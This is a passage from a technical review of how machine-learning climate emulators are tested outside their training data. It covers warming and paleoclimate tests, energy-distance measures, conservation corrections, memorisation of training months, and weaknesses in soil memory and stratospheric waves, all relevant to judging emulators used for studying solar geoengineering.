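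Runs with prescribed sea temperatures would teach an emulator how the atmosphere and land respond, but not how the ocean does. Clark and colleagues' emulator worked with a slab ocean, despite never having trained with one, because it correctly predicted the flows of heat into the water. But a slab ocean has no currents, and the difference between Lee and colleagues' two long simulations was in the Atlantic circulation. To cover changes in ocean circulation, the training set would also need long runs with a full ocean, in which the amount and latitude of injection change slowly and independently of carbon dioxide.

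## Testing the emulator outside its training data

Well-designed training runs make an emulator more likely to learn the right effects, but it still needs testing. The usual method is an out-of-distribution test, which runs the emulator under conditions unlike those in its training data and compares the result with an independent answer. For an emulator of a climate model, that answer comes from a new run of the climate model. Nobody can rerun ERA5 under those conditions, so testers of emulators trained on it have to rely on predictions from physics-based models.

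Test data must be kept out of training and out of developers' other choices, such as which of several trained networks to keep. This can leave very little data for testing. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, could fairly test hot days in two versions of ACE2 only on 2001 to 2010, because the developers had used the other 20 years of the 1990 to 2019 period for training or validation. The emulators reproduced their parents' temperature extremes but lost land memory, the tendency of unusual summer conditions over land to persist. The emulators ran with different sea temperature data from their parent SHiELD, so Zhang checked whether this difference could have caused the loss. A physics-based model that used the same data as the emulators showed no such loss.

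Held-out years are the easiest test. The table lists harder ones below it, in rough order.

| Test | What is new to the emulator | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out years | Different weather in a similar climate | Reanalysis or the parent |
| Held-out scenario | A new path of familiar forcings | A parent run |
| Stronger forcing | Values beyond the training range | A parent run, or other physics-based models |
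| Sudden forcing | Combinations such as high carbon dioxide over a cool ocean | A parent run |
| Different past climate | Another seasonal and regional pattern of sunlight | A parent run |
| The intervention itself | A forcing that the training data may not contain | A parent run with the intervention |

The order is rough because a past climate can be closer to the training data than strong warming is. Few groups have run the last test. Irvin and colleagues held out one injection experiment, Farley and colleagues simulated three uncoordinated actors, and others have tested downscaling methods on simulated solar geoengineering. Most large atmosphere emulators have no aerosol input, so the last test can't be run on them and the evidence about them comes from the other rows.

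### Eight models over warmer seas

AIMIP is the broadest comparison so far. Six groups submitted eight models, and the rules limited training to ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The groups then ran each model five times from October 1978 to December 2024 with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, which left 2015 to 2024 as the held-out test period. One model, DLESyM, was trained on data up to mid-2016, which included the first 18 months of that period.

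Henn and colleagues compared the results with the atmosphere of CM4. Most of the AI models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than CM4 did, and they reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better. These comparisons favored the AI models, which had trained on ERA5, whereas CM4's developers had not tuned it directly to match ERA5. The CM4 run also ended in 2014, so the comparison of average errors covers only years that the AI models had trained on. In the held-out decade, the AI models' errors tended to grow and most of the models were too cold, partly because some of them underestimate the recent warming trend.

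The groups then repeated the runs twice, once with every sea surface 2 K warmer and once with every one 4 K warmer. Physics-based models consistently show air just above the sea warming by about as much as the water, and land warming more, partly because drier ground loses less heat through evaporation. CM4 shows this pattern in the +4 K test. The AI models' results differed from one another far more than they had over the historical period.

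Henn and colleagues looked for an explanation in how each model handles gaps in the ocean data. Sea surface temperature has no value over land, but a neural network needs a number in every grid cell, so developers have to fill in the land cells.

| Model | Air over the sea | Land | What replaces the missing sea temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Warms about as expected | Warms more than the sea | The model's own land and ice values |
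| DLESyM | Warms about as expected | Warms more than the sea | Values interpolated from nearby ocean, also raised by 2 or 4 K |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Warms | Warms, without the extra warming | A constant, left unchanged |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Warms too little | Cools | The model's own land and ice values |
| cBottle-1.3 | Warms too little | Cools | A constant, left unchanged |
| MD-1.5 | Warms too little | Cools | A constant, left unchanged |

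(The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD and shares its simulated atmosphere.)

Keeping a fixed constant over land while the sea warms by 4 K creates a jump at every coastline that is absent from the network's training data, which could plausibly disrupt its predictions. But the two ArchesWeather models also use a constant and still warmed the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled the land without using one. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must also matter, such as the architecture and how it responds to changes that cover the whole globe.

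Three of the models cooled the land in this test. Confusing the effect of carbon dioxide with that of the warming sea can't fully explain this either. The models have no carbon dioxide input, but attributing all past warming to the sea should make them warm the land too much, not cool it. A more likely reason, though nobody has shown it, is that the record contains no large, uniform warming of the sea for them to learn from.

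The models did better on rainfall. Most of those that predict it showed the tropical rain belts getting wetter, as CM4 did. An emulator can therefore get the broad pattern of one variable right and the sign of another wrong in the same run.

Henn and colleagues acknowledge that these models were not built for this kind of test. They expected large errors from models trained only on ERA5, and they note that the results may be a poor guide to how useful a model is near today's climate. That is a good defence of a seasonal forecasting tool, and it applies in part to geoengineering, because an injection programme that held warming at 1 °C would keep the sea close to temperatures on record. But a user would still need to know how the cooler sea would affect the land, and a model that cools the land when the sea warms has not learned that relationship in a usable form.

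The weakness was already known when AIMIP began. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) reported that their emulator reproduced 80 years of temperature trends but responded unrealistically when they changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately. Uniform warming has since become a common test. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) applied it to ACE2-ERA5, NeuralGCM and cBottle and compared the results with those from AM4, the atmosphere model inside CM4. Clark and colleagues got an emulator to pass the +4 K test by adding runs with random carbon dioxide to its training data, so failure is not inevitable for neural networks.

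### How far NeuralGCM can be pushed

NeuralGCM did well in AIMIP, but two other sets of tests show its limits better. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), the paper that introduced it, tested it with the sea warmed by 1, 2 and 4 K. At 1 and 2 K, the changes in temperature and wind were broadly consistent with those in a physics-based model, but at 4 K the response looked very different.

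*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) examined a later version that includes random variation. For each kelvin of sea warming, global air temperature rose by 0.86 K and rainfall by 4.14%, both close to the averages for physics-based models. The response to 2 K of sea warming was again much closer to that of the physics-based models than the response to 4 K was.

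The global averages do not show errors higher in the atmosphere. NeuralGCM failed to reproduce the warming around the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, and it warmed the upper air over the poles too much. These errors weakened the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, which drives the jet streams, so the model reproduced only part of their expected strengthening and shift towards the poles. The errors, which the 0.86 K figure does not reflect, matter for sulphur injection because the droplets would heat the air just above that boundary.

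### New scenarios and a sudden jump

Emulators usually do well on a new scenario if it lies between the ones they trained on. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) reports that its emulator, trained with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide, accurately reproduced maps of temperature and rainfall at three times the carbon dioxide. It even matched extremely rare downpours. But the same emulator responded too quickly to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The test at three times the carbon dioxide used a settled climate, so it didn't measure how quickly the emulator responds to a change.

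ArchesClimate-SSP shows the same contrast in an emulator that also simulates part of the ocean. It imitates IPSL-CM6A-LR, a French Earth system model, in monthly steps, and takes greenhouse gases, six kinds of aerosol and ozone as inputs. Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, trained it on past climate and five future scenarios. They used two more scenarios and the abrupt quadrupling test when choosing between designs. Only one scenario, SSP5-3.4, was used for neither training nor design choices. Its carbon dioxide concentration peaks around the middle of the century and then falls, so it is a useful test for an emulator trained mostly on rising concentrations.

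The network's typical error on SSP5-3.4 was 0.97 K for land temperature in the last decade of the century. MESMER-M, an established statistical emulator, had an error of 1.10 K, even though Clyne and colleagues gave it the parent model's yearly mean temperatures. The two are best treated as equally accurate, because retraining the network from different random weights changed its error by as much as 22%, about twice the gap between the emulators. There was also only one run of the parent model, so part of each error comes from internal variability that no emulator could predict.

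Clyne and colleagues then quadrupled carbon dioxide in a single step. In the parent model, the surface warms quickly at first and then slowly for decades as the ocean takes up heat. ArchesClimate-SSP warmed by only 0.98 K after the first five years of the 80-year run. A second emulator with the same architecture, trained to give a single best prediction instead of an ensemble, warmed by 3.50 K between the first five years and the last five. It followed the parent model's slow rise but ended up too cool.

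Since the twins share an architecture, Clyne and colleagues suspect the training objective. ArchesClimate-SSP was trained on a score that rewards an ensemble for accuracy and the right spread, calculated separately for each month's prediction. That may lead the network to jump to the climate that usually accompanies the current forcing. Possible remedies include scoring a sequence of months together or giving the network a longer stretch of the past, but the team hasn't tried these yet. Including the upper ocean in the model did not prevent the fault.

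If an injection programme stopped, an emulator that jumps straight to the final climate could show one to two decades of returning warming happening in about five years. A study of how crops or forests would cope would then be based on warming that is too fast.

An emulator can also predict a held-out scenario well and still be wrong about individual causes. When Clyne and colleagues held nitrous oxide at its pre-industrial level in SSP5-3.4, the emulator's climate in 2100 was 2.0 K cooler, whereas a standard estimate of the gas's effect is 0.2 K. They attribute the tenfold error to the training scenarios, in which nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide rise together. Total warming in the unmodified SSP5-3.4 could not reveal the error because both gases were present.

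The emulator did better with aerosols. Clyne and colleagues compared historical runs with and without human-made aerosol changes. The emulator's temperature difference between the two runs closely followed the parent model's from 1850 to 2014, although it had never trained on the run without those changes. This is encouraging for questions about air pollution, but it is much weaker evidence that the emulator can be trusted on the effects of a sulphate layer in the stratosphere.

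### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

Strong warming exposes an emulator to new temperatures and new forcing at the same time, so a failure is hard to diagnose. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test*, chose a gentler case, the middle of the Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. The Earth's orbit was slightly different then, which changed how sunlight was spread over the seasons and latitudes, while carbon dioxide was only 20 parts per million below its pre-industrial level.

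One test used an ocean emulator trained on 3,500 months of a pre-industrial run of CESM2. The emulator was then given the surface heat, winds and sunlight from a CESM2 run of the mid-Holocene. In any region, at most 0.01% of CESM2's ocean temperatures and salinities in the mid-Holocene run fall outside the pre-industrial range, compared with up to 0.7% in a run where carbon dioxide has roughly doubled. In the mid-Holocene test, the emulator therefore had to respond to a new pattern of forcing but rarely had to produce values outside the range it was trained on.

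The emulator reproduced much of what happened near the surface. For the change in the seasonal cycle over the top 500 m of the Pacific, its pattern correlation with CESM2 was 0.87, but the change was only 66% as strong as in CESM2. It reproduced the long-term response less well. Over the top 1,000 m, the correlation was 0.64 in the tropical Pacific and 0.44 across the whole Pacific. Between 200 and 1,000 m worldwide, it was 0.01, which is essentially no skill. The emulator missed the slow build-up of heat changes in the ocean interior, which a study of long-running geoengineering would need to capture.

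Subel and Zanna also tested how much of the emulator's skill could come from its inputs alone. They trained a second network with the same architecture but no memory of the ocean's state, so it could only estimate that state from surface conditions. For the long-term response in the tropical Pacific, this network scored 0.77, at least as well as the real emulator, but for the seasonal change it scored only 0.27. The emulator's skill on the long-term response therefore need not reflect learned ocean dynamics, though its skill on the seasonal change probably does. Any test with prescribed inputs, including AIMIP's historical runs, could use a baseline of this kind.

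Developers usually train a network over many passes through the data and keep the version with the lowest error on held-out data from the same climate. In Subel and Zanna's tests, that error was not a reliable guide to skill in a different climate. They saved versions throughout four training runs, two on the pre-industrial climate and two on the mid-Holocene, and compared each version's error in its own climate with its skill in the other. If low error were a reliable guide, the two would have a strongly negative correlation. The rank correlation instead ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to 0.7 in the Atlantic. Late in training, the two networks trained on the pre-industrial climate lost most of their skill in the mid-Holocene Pacific, with average correlations of 0.21 and 0.12.

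The main results come from a version saved before that decline, which could be identified only from the mid-Holocene results. The published scores are therefore somewhat better than a developer would get by following the usual rule. Four training runs are too few to show what drives the relationship, but they are enough to show that a lower error in the training climate doesn't guarantee a better response to a new one.

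Real warming is a much harder test. *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing* (2024) trained three ocean emulators on a pre-industrial run, then drove them with the atmosphere of a world with doubled CO2. All three remained stable, but none reached the warmer range of temperatures, and their oceans were too cold almost everywhere.

### Measuring distance from the training data

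Calling one test harder than another is easier with a measure of how far its conditions lie from the training data. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, use the energy distance. For training data X and new data Y it is

D = 2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

E means an average over random draws. X is a random training example, Y is a random new one, and |X − Y| is the gap between them. X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same two sets. D is zero when the two sets have the same distribution and grows as they separate. Suppose the training temperatures are 10 and 12 °C and the new ones are 14 and 16 °C. The average gap between the sets is 4, and the average gap within each set is 1 (counting the cases where both draws are the same), so D = 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6.

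With several variables, the gap is the straight-line distance between two points, after rescaling each variable to remove the effect of its units. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues applied this to monthly global averages of temperature, rainfall, water vapour and pressure-level height in ERA5. The evidence of a shift from 1979 to 1988 conditions grew stronger in each later period, so held-out recent years are already a mild out-of-distribution test.

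The seasons provide a large shift in climate for testing an emulator. A network trained only on winter can be tested on summer, which is an unfamiliar climate, without running a new simulation. To check whether performance on an unseen season predicts performance under climate change, researchers first trained about 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall, using either the cool season alone or 1979 to 1988 alone. Designs that did better on the warm season also tended to do better on 2019 to 2025, and the link was statistically significant in three of four regions.

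The main experiment used emulators of clouds, convection and other processes smaller than a grid cell, which run inside a conventional climate model. Seven network designs, four regions, four training seasons and three random starts gave 336 trained models. Testing each on the three seasons it hadn't seen gave 1,008 results. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divided each error by the error of a model trained on the test season itself:

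relative error = (error in summer after training on winter) / (error in summer after training on summer)

A relative error of 1 means the change of season did not raise the error, and 1.5 means it raised the error by half. On average, relative error rose with energy distance in every region and for every network design. There were exceptions, including a few cases where training on another season worked better than training on the test season.

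A very simple physical formula for radiation, with 38 adjustable parameters, lost the least accuracy when the season changed but was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. A network split into separate parts for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the relevant inputs, lost less accuracy in new seasons than the other networks and was much more accurate than the formula.

These results come from single predictions by one component of a climate model, all within a ten-year simulation with no long-term climate change. They don't measure how quickly errors would grow in a century-long run of ACE2 or NeuralGCM. A change of season also involves no stratospheric heating, so even perfect scores would leave a large part of the response to sulphur injection untested.

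### Why warming tests don't cover aerosol cooling

Passing such a test is good evidence that the emulator is reliable under conditions between the training data and the test, for the variables and time scales tested. *Examining Earth's Fast Radiative Feedbacks Using Machine-Learning-Based Emulators of the Climate System* gives a physical reason to treat time scales separately. Some feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming or cooling that then strengthen or weaken it, act within weeks and already operate in the historical record. Others depend on decades of ocean change and often lead to climates with no recent counterpart. An emulator trained on the historical record could have learned the fast feedbacks, and a short test can check them, but neither the record nor a short test provides much evidence about the slow ones.

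Warming tests also leave the aerosol out. Take the invented rule for land warming used earlier and add a direct effect of the aerosol:

L = 1.3 S + 0.4 C − 2 A

S is again the warming of the sea, C the number of times carbon dioxide has doubled, and A the optical depth of the aerosol layer. An emulator that has learned 1.3 S + 0.4 C perfectly but ignores A correctly predicts 5.2 K of land warming in the +4 K test. It is also right for any amount of carbon dioxide, as long as A = 0. If injections with an optical depth of 0.2 hold the sea at its original temperature while carbon dioxide doubles, the true land warming is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 K, but the emulator predicts 0.4 K. No test with A = 0 could have revealed this error, however severe the test was.

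Warming tests differ from an aerosol injection by more than a missing term. A greenhouse test changes stratospheric temperature in the opposite direction from an injection, and the +4 K test has none of the regional contrasts that an injection would produce. CIDER's S-shaped curve for sea ice also shows that cooling isn't simply warming in reverse. Failing a warming test is therefore a good reason to doubt an emulator, but an emulator that passes still needs to be tested with the aerosol included.

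### Distance as a warning signal

Before trusting an answer about a new intervention, a user can measure how far its conditions lie from the training data. Measuring the variables together is important. Suppose, after rescaling, that half the training data has a cool sea and low carbon dioxide, (0, 0), and the other half has a warm sea and high carbon dioxide, (1, 1). A set of geoengineering and other unusual runs is split equally between a cool sea with high carbon dioxide, (0, 1), and a warm sea with low carbon dioxide, (1, 0). Each variable on its own has the same distribution as in training, so its energy distance is zero. The energy distance for both variables together is 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, because neither of the new combinations appears in the training data.

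An intervention's distance from the training data means little by itself. A user could run the parent climate model for several scenarios at different distances, plot the emulator's error against distance, and see where the proposed intervention falls. If it lies further out than every tested scenario, it is sensible to run the parent model on it. Nobody has yet published such an error curve for stratospheric injection in a whole-climate emulator.

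A small distance from the training data gives only limited reassurance. The mid-Holocene ocean was almost entirely within the training range, and the emulator still missed the response at depth. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that a distance calculated over many variables can hide a change in the few that matter for a particular output. The distance also doesn't reflect variables left out of the calculation. If optical depth is left out, a world with a thick sulphate layer and a well-controlled surface temperature could look almost identical to the present.

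The data for the calculation should come from the inputs or the parent, not from the emulator's simulation, because a failing emulator may drift back towards the climates it was trained on. For example, ACE2.1-ERA5 kept the air over the sea too cool when the water was 4 K warmer, so its simulated atmosphere would look closer to the training data than the correct one.

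## Checking physical consistency

Some checks need no parent run or observations for comparison, because they rely on rules that hold in any climate. Water that evaporates either stays in the air or falls again, and air that gains more heat than it loses must warm. If an emulator's output breaks one of these rules, something is wrong. Obeying the rules is weaker evidence that the output is right, because a wrong climate can obey them too.

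### The water budget

Let W be the water stored in the air, measured as the depth of the layer it would form if it all fell as rain. Averaged over the globe,

change in W per day = E − P

where E is evaporation and P is precipitation, both around 3 mm a day. The air holds only about a week's worth of rain, so the two can't differ by much for long. For a single column of air, the budget has one more term, the water that winds carry in or out. That term averages to zero over the whole planet.

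The first version of ACE did not enforce this budget. According to *ACE* (2023), the global error in the budget was usually below 0.1 mm a day but sometimes reached 0.4 mm, more than a tenth of all rainfall. The total mass of dry air also varied slightly, though it should stay constant.

For ACE2, Watt-Meyer and colleagues added four corrections after every six-hour step:

1. Set any negative humidity, rainfall or radiation to zero.
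2. Add the same amount to the surface pressure everywhere, so that the mass of dry air stays constant.
3. Multiply rainfall everywhere by one number, so that the global water budget balances.
4. Recalculate the water that winds carry into each column as whatever amount balances that column's budget.

The order ensures that no correction undoes an earlier one. The corrections also run during training, before the calculation of the error, so the network learns with them in place. The third one is

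corrected P = P × (global E − global change in W per day) / (global P)

This formula changes only the rainfall and leaves evaporation and stored water as the network predicted them. An error in either of those predictions carries over into the corrected rainfall.

### The energy budget

Energy is harder to track because it takes more forms. Clark and colleagues count the heat in the air, the latent heat in its water vapour and the energy the air has because of its height. They leave out the energy of the wind, which is comparatively small. The global budget, in watts per square metre, is

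change in stored energy = R_top − R_surface + LH + SH + F + H₀

R_top is the net radiation entering the atmosphere from space, and R_surface is the net radiation passing from the atmosphere into the ground and sea. LH is the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface, SH is the heat that passes directly from the surface to the air, and F is the heat released when precipitation freezes.

H₀ is a heating of about 1.13 watts per square metre in the atmosphere of SHiELD, the parent model, that none of the other terms explains. Clark and colleagues found it in every climate they checked, and they gave the emulator the same heating because it is meant to imitate SHiELD. Conserving energy "correctly" in this emulator therefore includes reproducing a small error in SHiELD.

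After each step, the correction adds the same tiny temperature change everywhere in the atmosphere to balance the budget. Warming the air above one square metre by 1 K takes about 10 million joules, so an imbalance of 1 watt per square metre needs a correction of only 0.002 K per step. If nothing opposed it, though, the same imbalance would change the temperature by about 3 K in a year.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues didn't constrain ACE2 to conserve energy, partly because SHiELD itself doesn't conserve it well. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) presents corrections for dry air, water and energy that developers can attach to many kinds of network. With these corrections, forecasts from FuXi, an AI weather model, obeyed the conservation laws.

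### A balanced budget with the wrong rainfall

ACE2-SOM, the emulator that responded too quickly to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, had the water corrections but not the energy correction. Its stored water rose by almost 10 mm in 90 days. Its rainfall initially fell by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the fall in SHiELD. Some fall is correct, but Clark and colleagues traced ACE2-SOM's mainly to the water correction rather than to an exaggerated real effect.

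The table gives a worked example for one early day. All values are in millimetres a day and are illustrative, chosen to match the reported fall in rainfall.

| | Evaporation | Rise in stored water | Rainfall | Budget error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quadrupling | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Emulator, before correction | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Emulator, after correction | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
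| Parent | 2.9 | about 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

The network had jumped towards a warmer and much more humid climate, but evaporation rose only modestly and couldn't supply the extra moisture. The correction therefore multiplied rainfall everywhere by 2.0 / 3.1 ≈ 0.65. This balanced the water budget exactly but removed about a third of the world's rain.

At 1.1 mm a day, the air would have gained 10 mm in nine days. Over the full 90 days, the gain averages only 10 / 90 ≈ 0.11 mm a day. The correction must therefore have been large at first and faded as the humidity approached its new level. A user who looked only at the three-month average would have missed most of the problem.

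The energy budget shows the inconsistency. Condensing 1 mm of water a day heats the air by about 29 watts per square metre, so a drop in rainfall of that size should cool the atmosphere by roughly 0.25 K a day unless something else replaces that heating. The direct effect of carbon dioxide is far too small to replace it, since the parent model's rainfall fell by only about 0.1 mm a day, equivalent to 3 watts per square metre. Yet the emulator's lower atmosphere warmed. *ACE2-SOM* attributes the overly fast warming to a failure to conserve energy.

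Clark and colleagues added a correction that forces the energy budget to balance, but it didn't fix the fault. The correction relies on the network's own predictions of the heat entering and leaving the atmosphere, which may be wrong, and it spreads the adjustment evenly over the globe. Their emulator trained on independently varied carbon dioxide came close to conserving energy even without the correction, which is better evidence that it learned the physics than a forced balance would be.

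The choice of which term to correct can change the sign of the answer. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, the standard ACE responded to extra carbon dioxide with more rain and less evaporation, a combination that can't last. Two versions retrained with water corrections both balanced the water budget, but the one that rescaled rainfall gave a response of the wrong size, and the one that rescaled evaporation gave a response of the wrong size and sign.

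It is sensible to save the network's uncorrected output and the size of each correction. If the rainfall factor stays close to 1 in an ordinary simulation but drops to 0.65 when the intervention starts, the user has a clear warning without needing a parent run.

### Right trends from the wrong inputs

Budget checks test whether variables are consistent at each moment. An emulator can pass them and still produce a trend for the wrong reason. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, looked for such cases in the eight AIMIP models. They compared the models' trends over 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5 and in physics-based models given observed sea temperatures, then checked the results for 2015 to 2024.

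The emulators had trained on nearly all of the first period, so its warming should have been easy to reproduce. Land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 K over those 34 years. The middle 90% of the physics-based runs warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 K, while the same range for the emulators was −0.28 to 1.18 K. The negative end comes from one model, MD-1.5, which cooled the land. Without it, the emulator range is 0.26 to 1.24 K, still more than twice as wide as the physics-based range.

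Some of the runs that did warm, those from the two ArchesWeather models, had an abrupt jump in global land temperature. The jump came in different years in different runs, between 1981 and 1994, and began in the stratosphere. A straight line fitted through such a jump looks like steady warming. The jump in Clark and colleagues' 1,000-year simulation also began in the stratosphere, so plotting stratospheric temperature against time is an easy precaution.

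Baxter and colleagues then ran ACE2-ERA5, which has a carbon dioxide input, 37 times with observed carbon dioxide and 37 times with carbon dioxide fixed. Sea temperatures warmed as observed in both sets, but the land stopped warming when carbon dioxide was fixed. Physics-based models given the same sea temperatures but pre-industrial levels of carbon dioxide and other forcings still warmed the land by 0.60 K, about two-thirds of the 0.90 K they produced with all forcings included. ACE2-ERA5 had matched the record by linking land warming to carbon dioxide directly, when most of that warming comes through the sea. For a geoengineered world with a cool sea and high carbon dioxide, it would probably predict land temperatures that are much too high.

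The same emulator, ACE2-ERA5, correctly attributed another trend, the strengthening since 1981 of a pattern of summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe. With carbon dioxide held fixed, 31% of the trend remained in the emulator, the same share that remained in the physics-based models with external forcings held fixed. An emulator's result on one variable is therefore little evidence of how it will do on another. All the emulators and physics-based models also underestimated the wind trend on average, even though the emulators had seen it in their training data.

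Most of the AIMIP models reproduced the stratospheric cooling in ERA5, although their inputs include neither of its real causes, rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. They had probably learned to associate a warmer sea with a colder stratosphere. If aerosol injection cooled the sea, such an emulator would therefore predict a warmer stratosphere. A real sulphate layer would also warm the stratosphere, so the emulator would appear to have captured the effect of an aerosol it has no input for.

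The clearest case of memorisation is cBottle-1.3's reproduction of the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle in the tropical stratospheric winds. The atmosphere generates this cycle internally, so sea temperatures don't determine its timing. An emulator driven only by sea temperatures might produce a realistic cycle, but it should not be able to match the actual dates. cBottle-1.3's correlation with the observed cycle was 0.98 from 1980 to 2014 and −0.1 from 2015. The model generates each sample separately from the month's sea temperatures and the date, with no information about the month before. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was matching these inputs to months in its training data and reproducing the winds from those months.

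Its land temperatures, by contrast, had a higher year-to-year correlation with ERA5 after the training years (0.87) than during them (0.78), though they became too cold. A model can evidently memorise one variable without memorising all of them, and variables that the sea largely controls seem less prone to memorisation.

A disagreement can also point to an error in the training data. In physics-based models, a moister tropical atmosphere goes with more warming higher up, because the extra vapour releases heat when it condenses. The AIMIP models show the same relationship, somewhat more weakly. ERA5 barely fits it because its humidity falls until the 1990s, a trend that other reanalyses contradict. An emulator that departs from ERA5 here may be closer to the real climate, so scoring emulators only on their match to ERA5 could mean rejecting the better one.

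### Land that forgets the rain

Rain affects the weather for weeks after it falls, because water evaporating from wet soil cools the air. When the soil is dry, more of the sun's energy heats the air instead. ACE2 has a variable for land surface temperature but none for soil moisture, so it has nowhere to store this information about past rain.

Zhang measured how long an unusually warm or cool day over land influences the days that follow. In summer, the correlation falls below 0.1 after 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5, but within 8 in the ACE2 emulators. Large-scale pressure patterns persisted about as long in the emulators as in SHiELD and ERA5, so the faster decline appears to come from the land.

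The more direct measure is the correlation between evaporation today and rainfall 14 to 30 days earlier. It is small even in the parents (0.078 in SHiELD and 0.043 in ERA5 in summer) because many other things affect evaporation on a given day. In the ACE2 emulators, it was only 17% to 23% as large. Zhang also tested which variable accounts for the correlation in the parents. Removing the part of evaporation that soil moisture explains eliminated 92% to 93% of the correlation, while removing the part that surface temperature explains left it intact.

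NeuralGCM shows why both measures are needed. Its summer land temperatures were about as persistent as ERA5's, after allowing for persistence over the ocean, but it kept only 19% of ERA5's rainfall memory. ERA5's soil moisture and evaporation also come from a land model, so the comparison tests fidelity to ERA5 more than accuracy about the real land surface.

This omission matters for aerosol injection because injection would change rainfall. Suppose it cut summer rain in some region by 0.2 mm a day. After 90 days the soil would have received 18 mm less water, evaporation would fall, and the air would warm, offsetting part of the intended cooling. ACE2 has no variable that tracks this deficit. An emulator could predict the change in rain correctly and still underestimate the drought and heat that follow.

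The water corrections cover only the air, so they would allow a desert to evaporate more water than ever fell on it. A user can check for this in any long simulation by comparing a region's evaporation with its rainfall over many years. Evaporation should not exceed rainfall unless rivers, irrigation, groundwater or melting ice supply the difference.

### Waves in the stratosphere

Sulphate would heat the tropical stratosphere, increasing its temperature contrast with the winter pole. This would strengthen the polar vortex, the ring of winds around the pole. Those winds interact with large atmospheric waves that rise from below, and this interaction can alter winter weather at the surface. An emulator that simulates the waves poorly could therefore get the regional effects of injection wrong even if it had the right amount of heating.

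Each wave makes the temperature, the east–west wind and the north–south wind depart from their averages around a circle of latitude by T′, u′ and v′. The average of v′T′ measures how strongly the wave travels upward, and the average of u′v′ measures how strongly it travels towards the pole or the equator. Together, these averages form the Eliassen–Palm flux, whose changes from place to place show where waves speed up or slow down the average wind.

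Small errors in temperature can cause large errors in this flux. Suppose v′ is typically 10 m/s and T′ is typically 5 K, with a correlation of 0.1. The average of v′T′ is then 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5. If an emulator's temperature is wrong by −0.025 × v′, its typical error is only 0.25 K, a twentieth of the normal variation. But the average of v′T′ changes by −0.025 × 10² = −2.5, which halves the flux. The temperature error would barely change a standard accuracy score.

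Lassen, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating inductive biases for machine learning emulation of sudden stratospheric warmings*, looked for errors of this kind. In a sudden stratospheric warming, waves disrupt the polar vortex. They ran a simplified, dry atmosphere model twice, once with a quiet vortex and once with added heating that generated waves and often disrupted the vortex. They trained ten kinds of network on each run to predict the atmosphere's state three hours ahead.

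The networks differed only moderately with the quiet vortex, but with the disturbed one, those that treated height as a third dimension did much better than those that stacked the levels as separate inputs. One type of transformer had an average temperature error of 0.055 K in its three-dimensional form and 0.118 K in its two-dimensional form.

Emulators with low error could still get the wave forcing wrong. Lassen and colleagues averaged 80 separate three-hour predictions from the ten days before one disruption. The emulators placed the main regions of wave forcing roughly correctly but misjudged its strength and position in the polar stratosphere. The largest errors were in the longest wave, which has one crest and one trough around the globe. The added heating had two crests and two troughs, so the longest wave probably arose from waves interacting within the stratosphere, and the emulators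 handled that interaction worst.

This is one event in a model with no moisture, radiation scheme or aerosol, and the networks learned from only 2,000 examples. It shows that the fault can occur, but not how common it is in larger emulators. Those may have a more basic problem, which is too little vertical detail in the stratosphere. The simplified model has 38 levels above 100 hPa (about 16 km), whereas ACE2 combines everything above about 20 km into a single layer. Sulphur injected at 20 km would sit at the bottom edge of that layer, and Lassen and colleagues found the largest errors at heights that all fall inside it. Watt-Meyer and colleagues report that ACE2 does produce sudden warmings, but a wind averaged over the whole layer can't show whether the waves that cause them are right.

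### Why dimming sunlight should reduce rainfall

One check for solar geoengineering is global rainfall, which should end up below its starting level if sunlight is dimmed just enough to cancel the warming from greenhouse gases. The reason is the atmosphere's energy budget. Condensing water vapour replaces most of the heat that the air loses as infrared radiation, so rainfall can increase only if the air loses more heat or gains less from other sources. In the physics-based model behind *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses*, evaporation supplies 87 watts per square metre and direct contact with the surface supplies another 20.

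Warmer air loses more heat, so rainfall rises with temperature, while extra carbon dioxide slows that heat loss. Dimming the sun reverses the effect of warming but does little to offset the effect of carbon dioxide on the air's heat loss, because most of the missing sunlight would have heated the surface.

SHiELD's rainfall fell by about 0.1 mm a day when carbon dioxide quadrupled, which suggests a fall of about 0.05 mm a day for each doubling. For a rough calculation, we can also assume that each kelvin of warming adds 0.09 mm a day, or 3%, and that a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3 K.

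- With the warming, rainfall changes by 3 × 0.09 − 0.05 = +0.22 mm a day.
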